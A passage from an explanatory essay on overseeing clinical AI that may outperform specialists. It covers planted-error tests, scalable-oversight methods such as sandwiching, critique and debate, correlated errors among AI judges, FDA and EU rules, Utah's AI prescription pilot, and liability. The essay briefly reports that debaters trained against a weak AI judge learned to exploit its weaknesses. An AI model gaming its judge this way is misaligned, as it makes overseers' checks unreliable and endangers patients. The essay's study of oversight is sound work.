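A hospital can also test the system on invented patients for whom the right answer is clear. For example, engineers could enter a patient with septic shock whose adrenal glands have failed and who has taken hydrocortisone every day for years. Stopping the drug could kill him, so the system should recommend it. They could then enter an identical record, except with healthy adrenal glands. If the advice is the same for both, the system may be overlooking the diagnosis. The hospital could run a few hundred such pairs every week and after every update, using a copy of the system so that no nurse acts on the advice.

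Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, describes such a procedure for chemistry teaching. She asked ChatGPT to evaluate a correct set of laboratory results and five versions with deliberate faults. It noticed three of the faults straight away, but found the other two only after she told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised unfounded doubts about the correct results, which is why a test needs correct cases as well as faulty ones. The pilot had only six conversations, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the model's performance.

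Lavinda cites a larger experiment from medicine, in which Omar and colleagues inserted one fabricated detail into each clinical case and collected 5,400 answers from six language models. Under ordinary instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50 to 82.7 percent of answers. A hospital whose system reads doctors' notes should test it with planted errors of this sort, because real notes contain them.

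Planted cases are good at catching a faulty update or a broken link to the laboratory. They can't test the advice on which the system outperforms specialists, because people have to know the answer to plant the case. They can also measure how often reviewers catch errors. If a hospital slips 50 known errors into the cases that specialists review and the specialists find 40, they are catching about 80 percent of errors of that kind. After n reviews that find no errors, the upper bound on the system's error rate is then about 3/(0.8n) instead of 3/n, although errors subtler than the planted ones would still be harder to find.

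### What a review of disagreements misses

Nobody can review every case, so it makes sense to start with those in which the specialist and the system disagree. In the example of 1,000 cases, they disagree in 200, so reviewing those would take a fifth of the work and could reveal 60 of the system's 100 errors. A sudden rise in disagreements may also be the earliest sign of a fault. It is also useful to notice when staff habitually ignore the system. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

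The other 40 errors are in cases where the specialist made the same mistake, so a review of disagreements would miss them. Shared mistakes are likely if the system learned from doctors' decisions, as in the earlier example of doctors who stopped treating patients over 80. They may also become more common as specialists learn from the system or stop questioning it. The hospital would then see fewer disagreements and might conclude that the system was improving.

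To find errors that the AI and the specialist share, reviewers need a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed. They also need to check those cases against something other than another specialist's opinion, such as a later biopsy or the results of the random comparisons described above. Other AI systems could review far more of these cases than people can, but they may have learned the same mistakes.

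### One error in many hospitals

Specialists don't all make the same mistakes. If doctors at one hospital wrongly avoid steroids in patients with liver failure and doctors at another don't, researchers can use a registry to compare the two hospitals. If both hospitals follow the same AI system, they share its mistakes, so neither looks unusual.

Suppose each of the 200 hospitals treats ten patients a year who have both septic shock and liver failure, and the system's advice raises their risk of death by ten percentage points. This would cause about 200 extra deaths a year nationally, but only about one at each hospital, where no one could distinguish it from bad luck. Comparing the hospitals wouldn't reveal the error, because the death rate would have risen in all of them.

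A shared system also lets developers correct a fault everywhere at once after someone finds it. Hospitals have to pool their results to find the fault, but they don't necessarily have to share patients' records. Each hospital can run the same checks on its own data and send only the totals to a central service. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested whether such monitoring is feasible, but only in computer simulations.

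Pooling is harder when hospitals tune the system locally, as they can with the new Epic model, because they no longer use quite the same system. But some variety between hospitals is useful. If the developers first sent each update to ten randomly chosen hospitals, a serious new fault would harm fewer patients, and the other 190 would provide a comparison.

### What incident reports capture

Regulators rely heavily on people to report harm. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals also have reporting duties. Reporting works best for faults people can see. If the system displayed one patient's advice on another patient's chart, a nurse might notice and the hospital could file a report within days. One detailed report can be enough to make the developers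 look for the same fault elsewhere.

The scheme is much worse at detecting bad advice that looks reasonable. If the man with septic shock dies after his specialist withholds hydrocortisone, his doctors will probably attribute his death to the shock. Nobody will file a report, because nobody will know there was an error. The scheme also doesn't cover software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device.

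Even when people file reports, the numbers are hard to interpret. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a 2026 review covering high-risk medical devices, finds that incident reports are often missing, incomplete or late, and give no denominator. Twelve reports of wrong advice would be much more alarming if the system had advised on 1,000 patients than if it had advised on a million. According to the review, researchers generally use such reports to identify possible problems to investigate, not as evidence that a device is safe. A hospital that has received no reports about its system therefore still knows very little about whether the system is safe.

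The manufacturer or a registry could instead look for harm without waiting for reports. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues, which found that only about 9 percent of FDA-approved AI tools for health care had a plan for surveillance once in use.

### Going back over past decisions

When someone finds a fault, the hospital also has to find the patients it may have affected. Suppose the engineers discover that for six weeks the system misread lactate results from a new analyser. They correct the fault and rerun the system on the data from all 50 patients who had septic shock in those weeks. The advice on hydrocortisone changes for seven of them, and specialists had followed the original advice for five of those seven.

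Reviewers can check a past recommendation for errors only if the hospital recorded the version of the system, the data as they stood at that moment, the advice, and what the specialist did. The current chart isn't enough, because staff may have corrected or added results since. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* likewise recommends locking each version and recording the data and software used to build it.

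A recall is more useful when the error can still be corrected. If the system had wrongly dismissed moles as harmless, the hospital could call those patients back and a dermatologist could still remove a cancer. For the five patients with septic shock, it is too late to change the decision about steroids. The hospital can tell them or their families that the advice was based on a wrong lactate result, but not whether the other treatment would have changed what happened.

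## Using other AI systems to check the recommendations

AI systems can review recommendations much faster than specialists can, and developers already use them to grade other AI systems' clinical writing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Doctors could check older risk calculators against recorded deaths and complications, but there is no single correct version of a paragraph written by a language model. Clinicians also can't read these paragraphs as fast as models produce them.

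The reviewers of a superhuman system may also know less than it does. Most work on scalable oversight relies on the hope that judging an argument, or finding a flaw in it, is easier than producing the answer.

### When checking is easier than answering

This is often true in medicine. Choosing the best ten drugs for a patient with several illnesses is hard, but ten drugs form only 45 pairs, and a pharmacist can look up whether each pair is dangerous. If a second AI flags one pair as dangerous, the pharmacist only has to look up that pair.

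Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, say that such a check is useful only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. If one of the 45 pairs is dangerous and the pharmacist looks up nine at random, she has a one in five chance of finding it. Their model also allows for human mistakes, which limit how many checks are useful. If she wrongly fails a sound claim in 2 percent of checks, and rejects a claim after one failure, she will reject about a third of sound claims when she checks each one 20 times.

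The advice against hydrocortisone depends on a pattern across a million records. The specialist could pull out 100 of them and confirm that each gives the right drug and the right date of death. All 100 could be correct even if the drug only looked harmful because doctors gave it to sicker patients. Her checks would therefore almost certainly miss the error that matters most, and so would a second AI that repeated the calculation on the same records.

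### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, a method Cotra proposed, people who know less than the experts try to get reliable answers from a model without expert help, and experts then grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example, in which people with no medical training would try, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature, to get a model to give only sound advice.

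Their experiment used easier material. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to read. They could question a chatbot freely. Some asked it about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether its answers were consistent.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
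| Model alone, by the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who knew less than the experts did better with the model's help than the model did alone. But each row for people averages only four participants, because the researchers dropped one from each group of five for doing too well without help. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. The specialist would get no such feedback about hydrocortisone. When the participants' pooled answer to an exam question had the highest confidence level, it was right 81 percent of the time, and Bowman and colleagues say the method is too weak for high-stakes use.

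Later work has applied the design elsewhere. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, non-experts direct a model that plans software. A close medical equivalent is the randomised study in the current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark of harmful advice. In that study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for cases that had originally gone to specialists, and the researchers scored the plans using specialists' ratings. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable suggestions from the AI. They also scored lower than many AI systems did alone, whereas the people in the 2022 experiment had outperformed the model they worked with.

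For hydrocortisone, trial results would have to replace the experts. Junior doctors could use the system to predict which patients benefited in a steroid trial before its results were public, and the results would then show how accurate their predictions were.

### Critique by a second model

A hospital could also ask another model to find flaws in the system's advice. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

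*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps weaker AI judges. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer. In one condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single critique, so the method takes fairly little computation.

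The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Their tasks also had answers that a computer could verify.

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) cites a benchmark on which Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o correctly judged whether a clinical text contained an error in about 70 percent of cases. The best doctor scored 0.77 at correcting the errors, and the best model scored 0.70. Those models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

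Critique seems best suited to catching omissions, which made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study. If a plan leaves out a necessary blood test, a critic can name the test and a doctor can see at once that it is missing. Wu and colleagues also found that teams of AI models gave safer advice than single general-purpose models.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see, but often didn't when the judge had the same information.

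In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate by asking 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when two copies of the model argued opposite sides, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent when a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. When the single copy argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49 percent of their final answers were still right. The specialist in the invented case also hears only one side, although her system would be wrong much less than half the time.

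*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment, which had 507 human participants. The researchers used unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

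Replacing the human judge with an AI gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The format may matter too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak AI judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when the two models worked to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

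### A debate about hydrocortisone

Suppose the hospital stages a debate about the man with septic shock. The system argues against hydrocortisone, repeating its printed reasons and citing two trials, CORTICUS and ADRENAL, in which the drug did not reduce deaths. Another model argues for the drug, replying that his noradrenaline dose is still rising and that fewer of the treated patients died in a third trial, APROCCHSS. The system answers that those patients also received a second steroid.

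The specialist can verify all of this from the chart and the trial reports, if she opens them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 physicians a model's answers with citations, without telling them that some were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

The debate might turn up a fact that settles whether to give hydrocortisone. For example, the model arguing for the drug might find that the man took prednisolone, another steroid, for arthritis until last month. His adrenal glands may therefore be unable to make the cortisol he needs. The specialist can confirm the prescription with the man's pharmacist, and it would be a strong reason to give hydrocortisone whatever the system forecasts.

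If there is no such fact, the remaining dispute is about confounding in the records. The system reports that it adjusted for hundreds of measurements, and the opposing model responds that nurses notice signs they never write down. Nobody in the room can check whether those signs explain the gap of 12 percentage points. If the specialist declares a winner now, she is judging which model argues better. The debate has shown her what the two models disagree about, but another round would not settle it.

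### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong training tries to improve a system's answers, whereas the methods so far check them. It trains a strong model on labels from a less capable supervisor. This can work if the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge and needs the labels mainly to learn which task to perform. Burns and colleagues showed in 2024 that weak supervision can draw out abilities the supervisor lacks.

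One way to measure success is

(accuracy with weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose junior doctors label chest X-rays for pneumonia and are right 70 percent of the time. A model trained on their labels reaches 82 percent, and the same model trained on correct labels reaches 90. Training on the juniors' labels therefore closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between 70 and 90, or 60 percent of it. If the juniors' mistakes are random, the model has no consistent error to learn, but if they always mistake fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, it will probably learn to do the same.

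*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes a different approach, training a model on easy problems, where human labels are reliable, and then using it on hard ones. For steroids, developers could train on patients whose treatment the trials have settled and hope that what the model learns applies to patients whose treatment is still disputed. They couldn't confirm that it did without correct answers for those patients.

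Recent experiments combine weak supervision with debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved their mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study, debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

### Errors that both models share

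All these methods are much weaker if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system. Suppose a reviewing AI catches 90 percent of the system's errors, and its misses have nothing to do with the system's. Then 10 percent of errors pass. Now suppose that half of all errors are invisible to both models, perhaps because both learned from the same confounded records. The reviewer misses that half entirely and 10 percent of the rest, so 55 percent of errors pass. In general,

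share of errors that pass = s + (1 − s)m

where s is the share invisible to both models and m is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer misses. Adding another reviewer with the same blind spots and the same 90 percent success on visible errors would only lower the figure from 55 to 50.5 percent.

Tests on radiology questions suggest that AI models do make the same mistakes as one another. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), groups of three models voted on 200 multiple-choice questions. All three picked the same wrong option on 5.9 percent of questions, and voting did no better than the best model in the group. If three models each missed a quarter of the questions independently and spread their mistakes evenly over four wrong options, they would all pick the same wrong option on about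 0.1 percent of questions. On each of the 15 riskiest questions, more than half of the 34 models tested chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient.

AI models also tend to share errors outside medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

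Using a reviewer from another company may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, which may make it harder to find a good reviewer for a superhuman system. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on estimation problems, found no clear difference in shared error between models of the same family and others.

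Medical researchers often ignore the problem. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies that used AI to grade medical AI. GPT models were the only judges in 27 of them, and 13 involved no human experts. Li and colleagues point out that high agreement between a judge and the model it grades doesn't show whether the assessment is correct or both models lack the same knowledge.

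### Measuring the overlap

Because people can plant only errors they recognise, planted errors may all come from the half of errors that the reviewer can see. The reviewer would then catch 90 percent of them, and the hospital would conclude that 10 percent of errors get past the reviewer when the true figure is 55 percent.

Outcome records can correct this. Suppose biopsies later reveal 40 wrong diagnoses by the system, and the reviewer had flagged 18 of them (45 percent) at the time. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of planted errors, then 0.9 × (1 − s) = 0.45, so s is about one half. With only 40 errors, the 45 percent could be off by about 15 points either way, but the hospital would know its planted cases were far too easy.

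Developers can then try a reviewer with different training data and see whether it catches more of those 40. The data has to differ in a way that affects the suspected error. For hydrocortisone, a reviewer trained on individual patients' results from randomised trials would be more useful than one trained on another country's hospital records, which could be confounded in the same way.

If several models give a different answer from the official one, the official answer may be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) looks for medical questions on which all twelve of its models are marked wrong and at least eight choose the same answer. These questions should be checked against outcomes, because the models that agree may be right or may share a mistake.

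### Judges who reward what looks right

One reply to Cotra's 2021 post argued that human feedback would teach models to look good to their supervisors without being good. The commenter compared this to hiring a lawyer, where a business owner knows what he wants from a contract but can't tell whether the lawyer's wording achieves it, and said that centuries of practice had not produced a good solution. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem but thought successful sandwiching would have to do more than collect human approval.

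The objection also applies to AI judges, particularly if developers tune them to agree with doctors. But it is weaker in medicine than in many other fields, because outcomes can show how often a judge approves bad advice. Suppose the system diagnoses 500 moles, an AI judge approves or rejects each diagnosis, and every patient then has a biopsy. The biopsies show that 90 percent of the diagnoses are correct, and that the judge approved 95 percent of the correct ones but also 60 percent of the wrong ones. Among approved diagnoses, 93 percent are correct, only about three percentage points more than among all the system's diagnoses.

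Outcomes can also inform the judge's standards. *CLR-voyance* (2026) grades advice about hospital patients using criteria designed to take outcomes into account. Physicians reviewed and edited these criteria. A hospital would still need to audit such a judge on patients whose outcomes were not used to train it or develop its criteria.

A good result on moles wouldn't show that the judge can assess advice about steroids. To find out, hospitals could run a randomised trial of the system's advice, like the one described earlier, and record the judge's verdict on each recommendation beforehand. If following the advice saved as many lives when the judge had rejected it as when the judge had approved it, the judge's approval would be useless for this decision, however convincing its reasons sounded.

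## Permission, liability and the patient's consent

Even if a trial showed that patients did better when doctors followed the system, the hospital would need legal permission to use it. It would also need to know who pays when the advice does harm, and what to tell the man's wife. How well a doctor can understand the advice matters under both American and European law, but for different purposes. In the United States, it helps determine whether regulators examine the software at all. In the European Union, developers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, among other requirements.

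### When American law treats advice software as a device

Congress exempted some advice software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
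3. It supports a health professional's decision, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a medical device, and its developer generally has to satisfy the FDA's device rules before selling it.

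The invented system fails the condition about independent review. The specialist can confirm that the man's lactate is falling, but not that hydrocortisone would raise his risk of death by 12 percentage points. If she withholds the drug because of that estimate, she is relying primarily on the system's recommendation. Good trial results would give her a reason to trust the system in general, but she still couldn't review the basis for its recommendation in his case.

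A developer could reply that the FDA asks for less than this. In its current nonbinding guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends allowing independent review through a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. A developer could do all of this for a system whose calculations nobody can follow. When asked about large language models at a March 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using one may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review.

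An opaque program with a good label might avoid regulation as a device if it gave routine advice, such as which allergy drugs to consider. The invented system almost certainly wouldn't. The FDA expects software to use information whose relevance is supported by accepted sources, but this system uses a pattern that medicine has never described. The agency also thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. The system would probably fail other conditions too, since the FDA treats hourly readings of oxygen and heart rate as a pattern, and intensive-care monitors produce such readings constantly.

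Software that fails the conditions can still be sold, but its developer has to give the FDA evidence, which is roughly what London would want for software that doctors can't check. But the FDA allows many devices onto the American market because they resemble one already on sale, without a new trial of whether patients live longer. A hospital would therefore have to read the evidence behind the FDA's decision, not just check whether the system had passed.

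### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The four conditions stayed the same because they are in the statute, but the agency now reads them more leniently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) are legal commentaries that describe the changes.

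| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Made the software a device | Still fails a condition, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for a disease | Made the software a device | The FDA treats some scores with the same leniency |
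| Advice on time-critical decisions | Failed the condition about supporting professionals | Fails mainly because the professional has no time to review the basis |
| Explaining the algorithm | Extensive disclosure | A summary with as much detail as the user needs |

The town hall gave examples of how the FDA now applies its device rules. The agency won't enforce them for software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one choice is clinically appropriate. Software that searches a patient's data for signs of sepsis and raises an alert is a device. So is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, though software that predicts one over a longer period may not be.

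The new leniency doesn't cover advice on hydrocortisone, because the sepsis guideline leaves doctors free to give or withhold it. But Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so a developer might argue that withholding the drug is the only appropriate option because the system forecasts more deaths with it. That argument would be circular, because it relies on the forecast that needs checking.

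Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw its leniency if it sees a need. They welcome much of the revision but wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety, because risk scores that nobody has properly validated could harm patients. The agency also made the changes without asking for public comment. Covington adds that the FDA still hasn't explained how AI products can meet the conditions.

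### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
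- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular situation;
- stop it safely.

A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if European device law requires an independent body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of these devices, including software that supports clinical decisions. Industry groups wanted only device law to apply to them, and the European Parliament proposed something similar, but the final agreement kept them under both device law and AI law.

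The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave developers more time to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or policing, from 2 December 2027. The Commission may also exempt products from parts of the AI Act where other law already imposes equivalent duties. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, so the rules could change again before 2028.

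The specialist could probably satisfy much of Article 14 even if she cannot check the system's reasoning. She can learn that it was tested on septic shock but hardly at all on patients with liver failure. She can interpret its forecasts correctly and refuse its advice. The article does not require her to confirm each step that led to the recommendation.

The specialist would have more trouble noticing malfunctions. She could catch a tenfold overdose but not a small rise in deaths. Article 14 allows for measures by the hospital as well as features of the software, so the hospital could assign that part of the oversight to a team that monitors results. Without such a team, she could reject the advice but would often have no good way of knowing when she should.

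*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14's aim of preventing or minimising risks that remain after the other requirements have been met. By that standard, a hospital should test whether oversight makes patients safer. As the section on disagreements showed, vetoes can do more harm than good if the specialist rejects sound advice too often. But Article 14 makes it difficult to remove the veto altogether, because someone must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". A hospital that let specialists veto advice only when they knew facts the system lacked would have to argue that this limit was appropriate and proportionate.

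### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than most places towards letting AI make medical decisions alone. Through a regulatory sandbox, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular state laws for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a chatbot renews prescriptions. A patient visits a website and proves who he is. The chatbot asks about his medicines and medical history, and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

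The chatbot may only issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) adds that the chatbot cannot renew commonly abused pain and ADHD drugs.

In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews every renewal the chatbot recommends. The chatbot is meant to work autonomously later, with doctors seeing only the cases it refers to them. In July, Doctronic expected to make that change soon.

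The state has published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Chatbot's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
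| Refer to a physician | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 thought the referral too cautious |

The Medical Licensing Board had already objected. Its head, the family physician Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports. In a letter that spring, 11 board members asked the state to suspend it, arguing that renewing a prescription involves checking for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The office replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation and that the chatbot could not change treatments. This addressed the board's immediate worry but not what would happen once the reviews stopped. The pilot's oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors.

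It's also unclear whether Utah had the authority to approve the pilot alone. States license doctors, but the FDA oversees medical devices. Doctronic considers its chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the state. Some experts told ABC News that the chatbot fell under the FDA's jurisdiction, and the company wouldn't say whether it had sought the agency's permission.

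Utah expanded the programme in October and brought licensing officials and outside evaluators into the process. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports agreements with the state's two largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, under which they can propose further tests. An Intermountain executive justified the effort by predicting that up to 40 percent of today's providers will have retired by 2035. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes three new pilots, each with a 12-month agreement:

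- Nolla Health will use AI to treat mild to moderate acne, with dermatologists helping to oversee the programme.
- Expect Fitness will use AI to help physical therapists treat more women with pelvic-health problems.
- August AI will test renewals of about 148 medicines for chronic conditions, starting with lower-risk drugs.

The acne pilot will go beyond renewals by letting the AI examine patients and prescribe without direct human supervision, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026).

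### What agreement with physicians can show

Physicians' judgment is a reasonable standard for renewing a blood-pressure prescription. They know what to check, the information is mostly on record, and a doctor can usually correct a mistaken renewal at the next visit. If they agree with nearly all the chatbot's renewals, it is probably doing the task about as well as they would. The 65 cases where they wanted more information deserve the most attention, because an autonomous chatbot would have renewed those prescriptions.

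Even for this task, agreement is limited evidence. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily have missed a symptom it never asked about. They may also have approved some renewals out of automation bias. Counting the patients who later had side effects or went to hospital would help with both problems, but the count would have to cover a great many patients to rule out rare harms.

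Specialists' agreement with a superhuman system can't justify using it for high-stakes decisions, because the system is valuable only where it disagrees with them and is right. If specialists agreed with 91 percent of its advice on steroids, the other 9 percent could include its worst mistakes or account for all the lives it would save. To find out which, a hospital would need to run a randomised trial on the cases where the system and the specialists disagree.

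### A licence for AI

In JAMA in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel both support a licence even though they disagree about whether doctors will improve on AI or get in its way. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for one. He told ABC News that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, without the years of training and testing that doctors go through. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

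Approving a medical device differs from licensing a doctor. A regulator approves a device for a stated use, based on evidence about that use. A licensing board licenses a doctor after examinations and supervised practice, and trusts her to recognise the limits of her competence. The board can later investigate complaints and suspend her.

Some of this would suit AI. Utah's opening phase already resembles supervised practice, and a licence that expired would require the developer to keep producing evidence. A licensing body could also set conditions for each step from advice to autonomy. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warned in JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep", in which a company changes its tool after the state has accepted it and nobody examines the new version as closely. Tying each licence to one version and one task would guard against this.

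Giving a medical AI a broad licence like a doctor's would be a mistake. A doctor who passes her examinations can usually handle related problems too, whereas an AI may forecast deaths very well and choose drugs badly. In examinations written by specialists, the AI would also lose marks for some answers that were better than the specialists' own. Suspending a doctor affects only her patients, but suspending an AI could remove it from 200 hospitals in a day. A regulator might hesitate to do that, particularly if the hospitals' doctors were out of practice at deciding alone.

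The best arrangement for the invented system would probably require evidence for a stated use, as device approval does. It would also borrow three features from licensing: a supervised initial period, renewal and the power to suspend. Neither device approval nor licensing would help much without a trial that measured survival.

### Liability when a specialist decides

A patient or family who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below what a competent specialist would have provided and that this caused the harm, not just that the doctor made a wrong decision.

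| | The choice proves right | The choice proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist follows the system | No harm, so normally no claim | She has to show that a competent specialist could have followed the advice; the family may also sue the hospital or the developer |
| The specialist vetoes the system | No harm, so normally no claim | She has to defend her own judgement, and the family can use the system's recorded advice against her |

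The specialist has a good defence whether she gives hydrocortisone or withholds it, because competent doctors do both. The family would also struggle to prove that her choice caused the death. Suppose she vetoes the system's advice, gives the drug, and the man dies. Even if the system's forecasts are exactly right, 29 of the 41 deaths among 100 such patients given the drug would have happened without it. If the drug saves none of these patients, it caused the other 12 deaths, so the chance that it caused his is about 29 percent. Civil courts usually require more than 50 percent, so on this reasoning the drug would have to more than double the risk of death before the family could win. Some American states allow claims for a lost chance of survival, which could give the family part of the damages.

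Liability matters more where most specialists would make the same choice and the system recommends something else. Suppose that in the 200 disagreements from the earlier example, the specialist's colleagues would have sided with her every time. If she vetoes the system in all 200, she is wrong in 160, but she can defend each decision as ordinary practice. If she follows the system, she is wrong in only 60, but in each of those she has departed from what her colleagues would have done. Vetoing the system is therefore safer for her in court, even though it harms 100 more patients.

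If courts came to regard following a proven system as ordinary practice, doctors would be under pressure to follow it rather than override it. A doctor might then withhold hydrocortisone on the system's advice, even after noticing that a faulty pump had misled it, because overriding the system would be harder to defend. A hospital could reduce the pressure in both directions by adopting a clear rule for disagreements and promising to defend any doctor who follows the rule. A short written reason for each override would protect the doctor and help reviewers.

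### Who pays when no clinician decides

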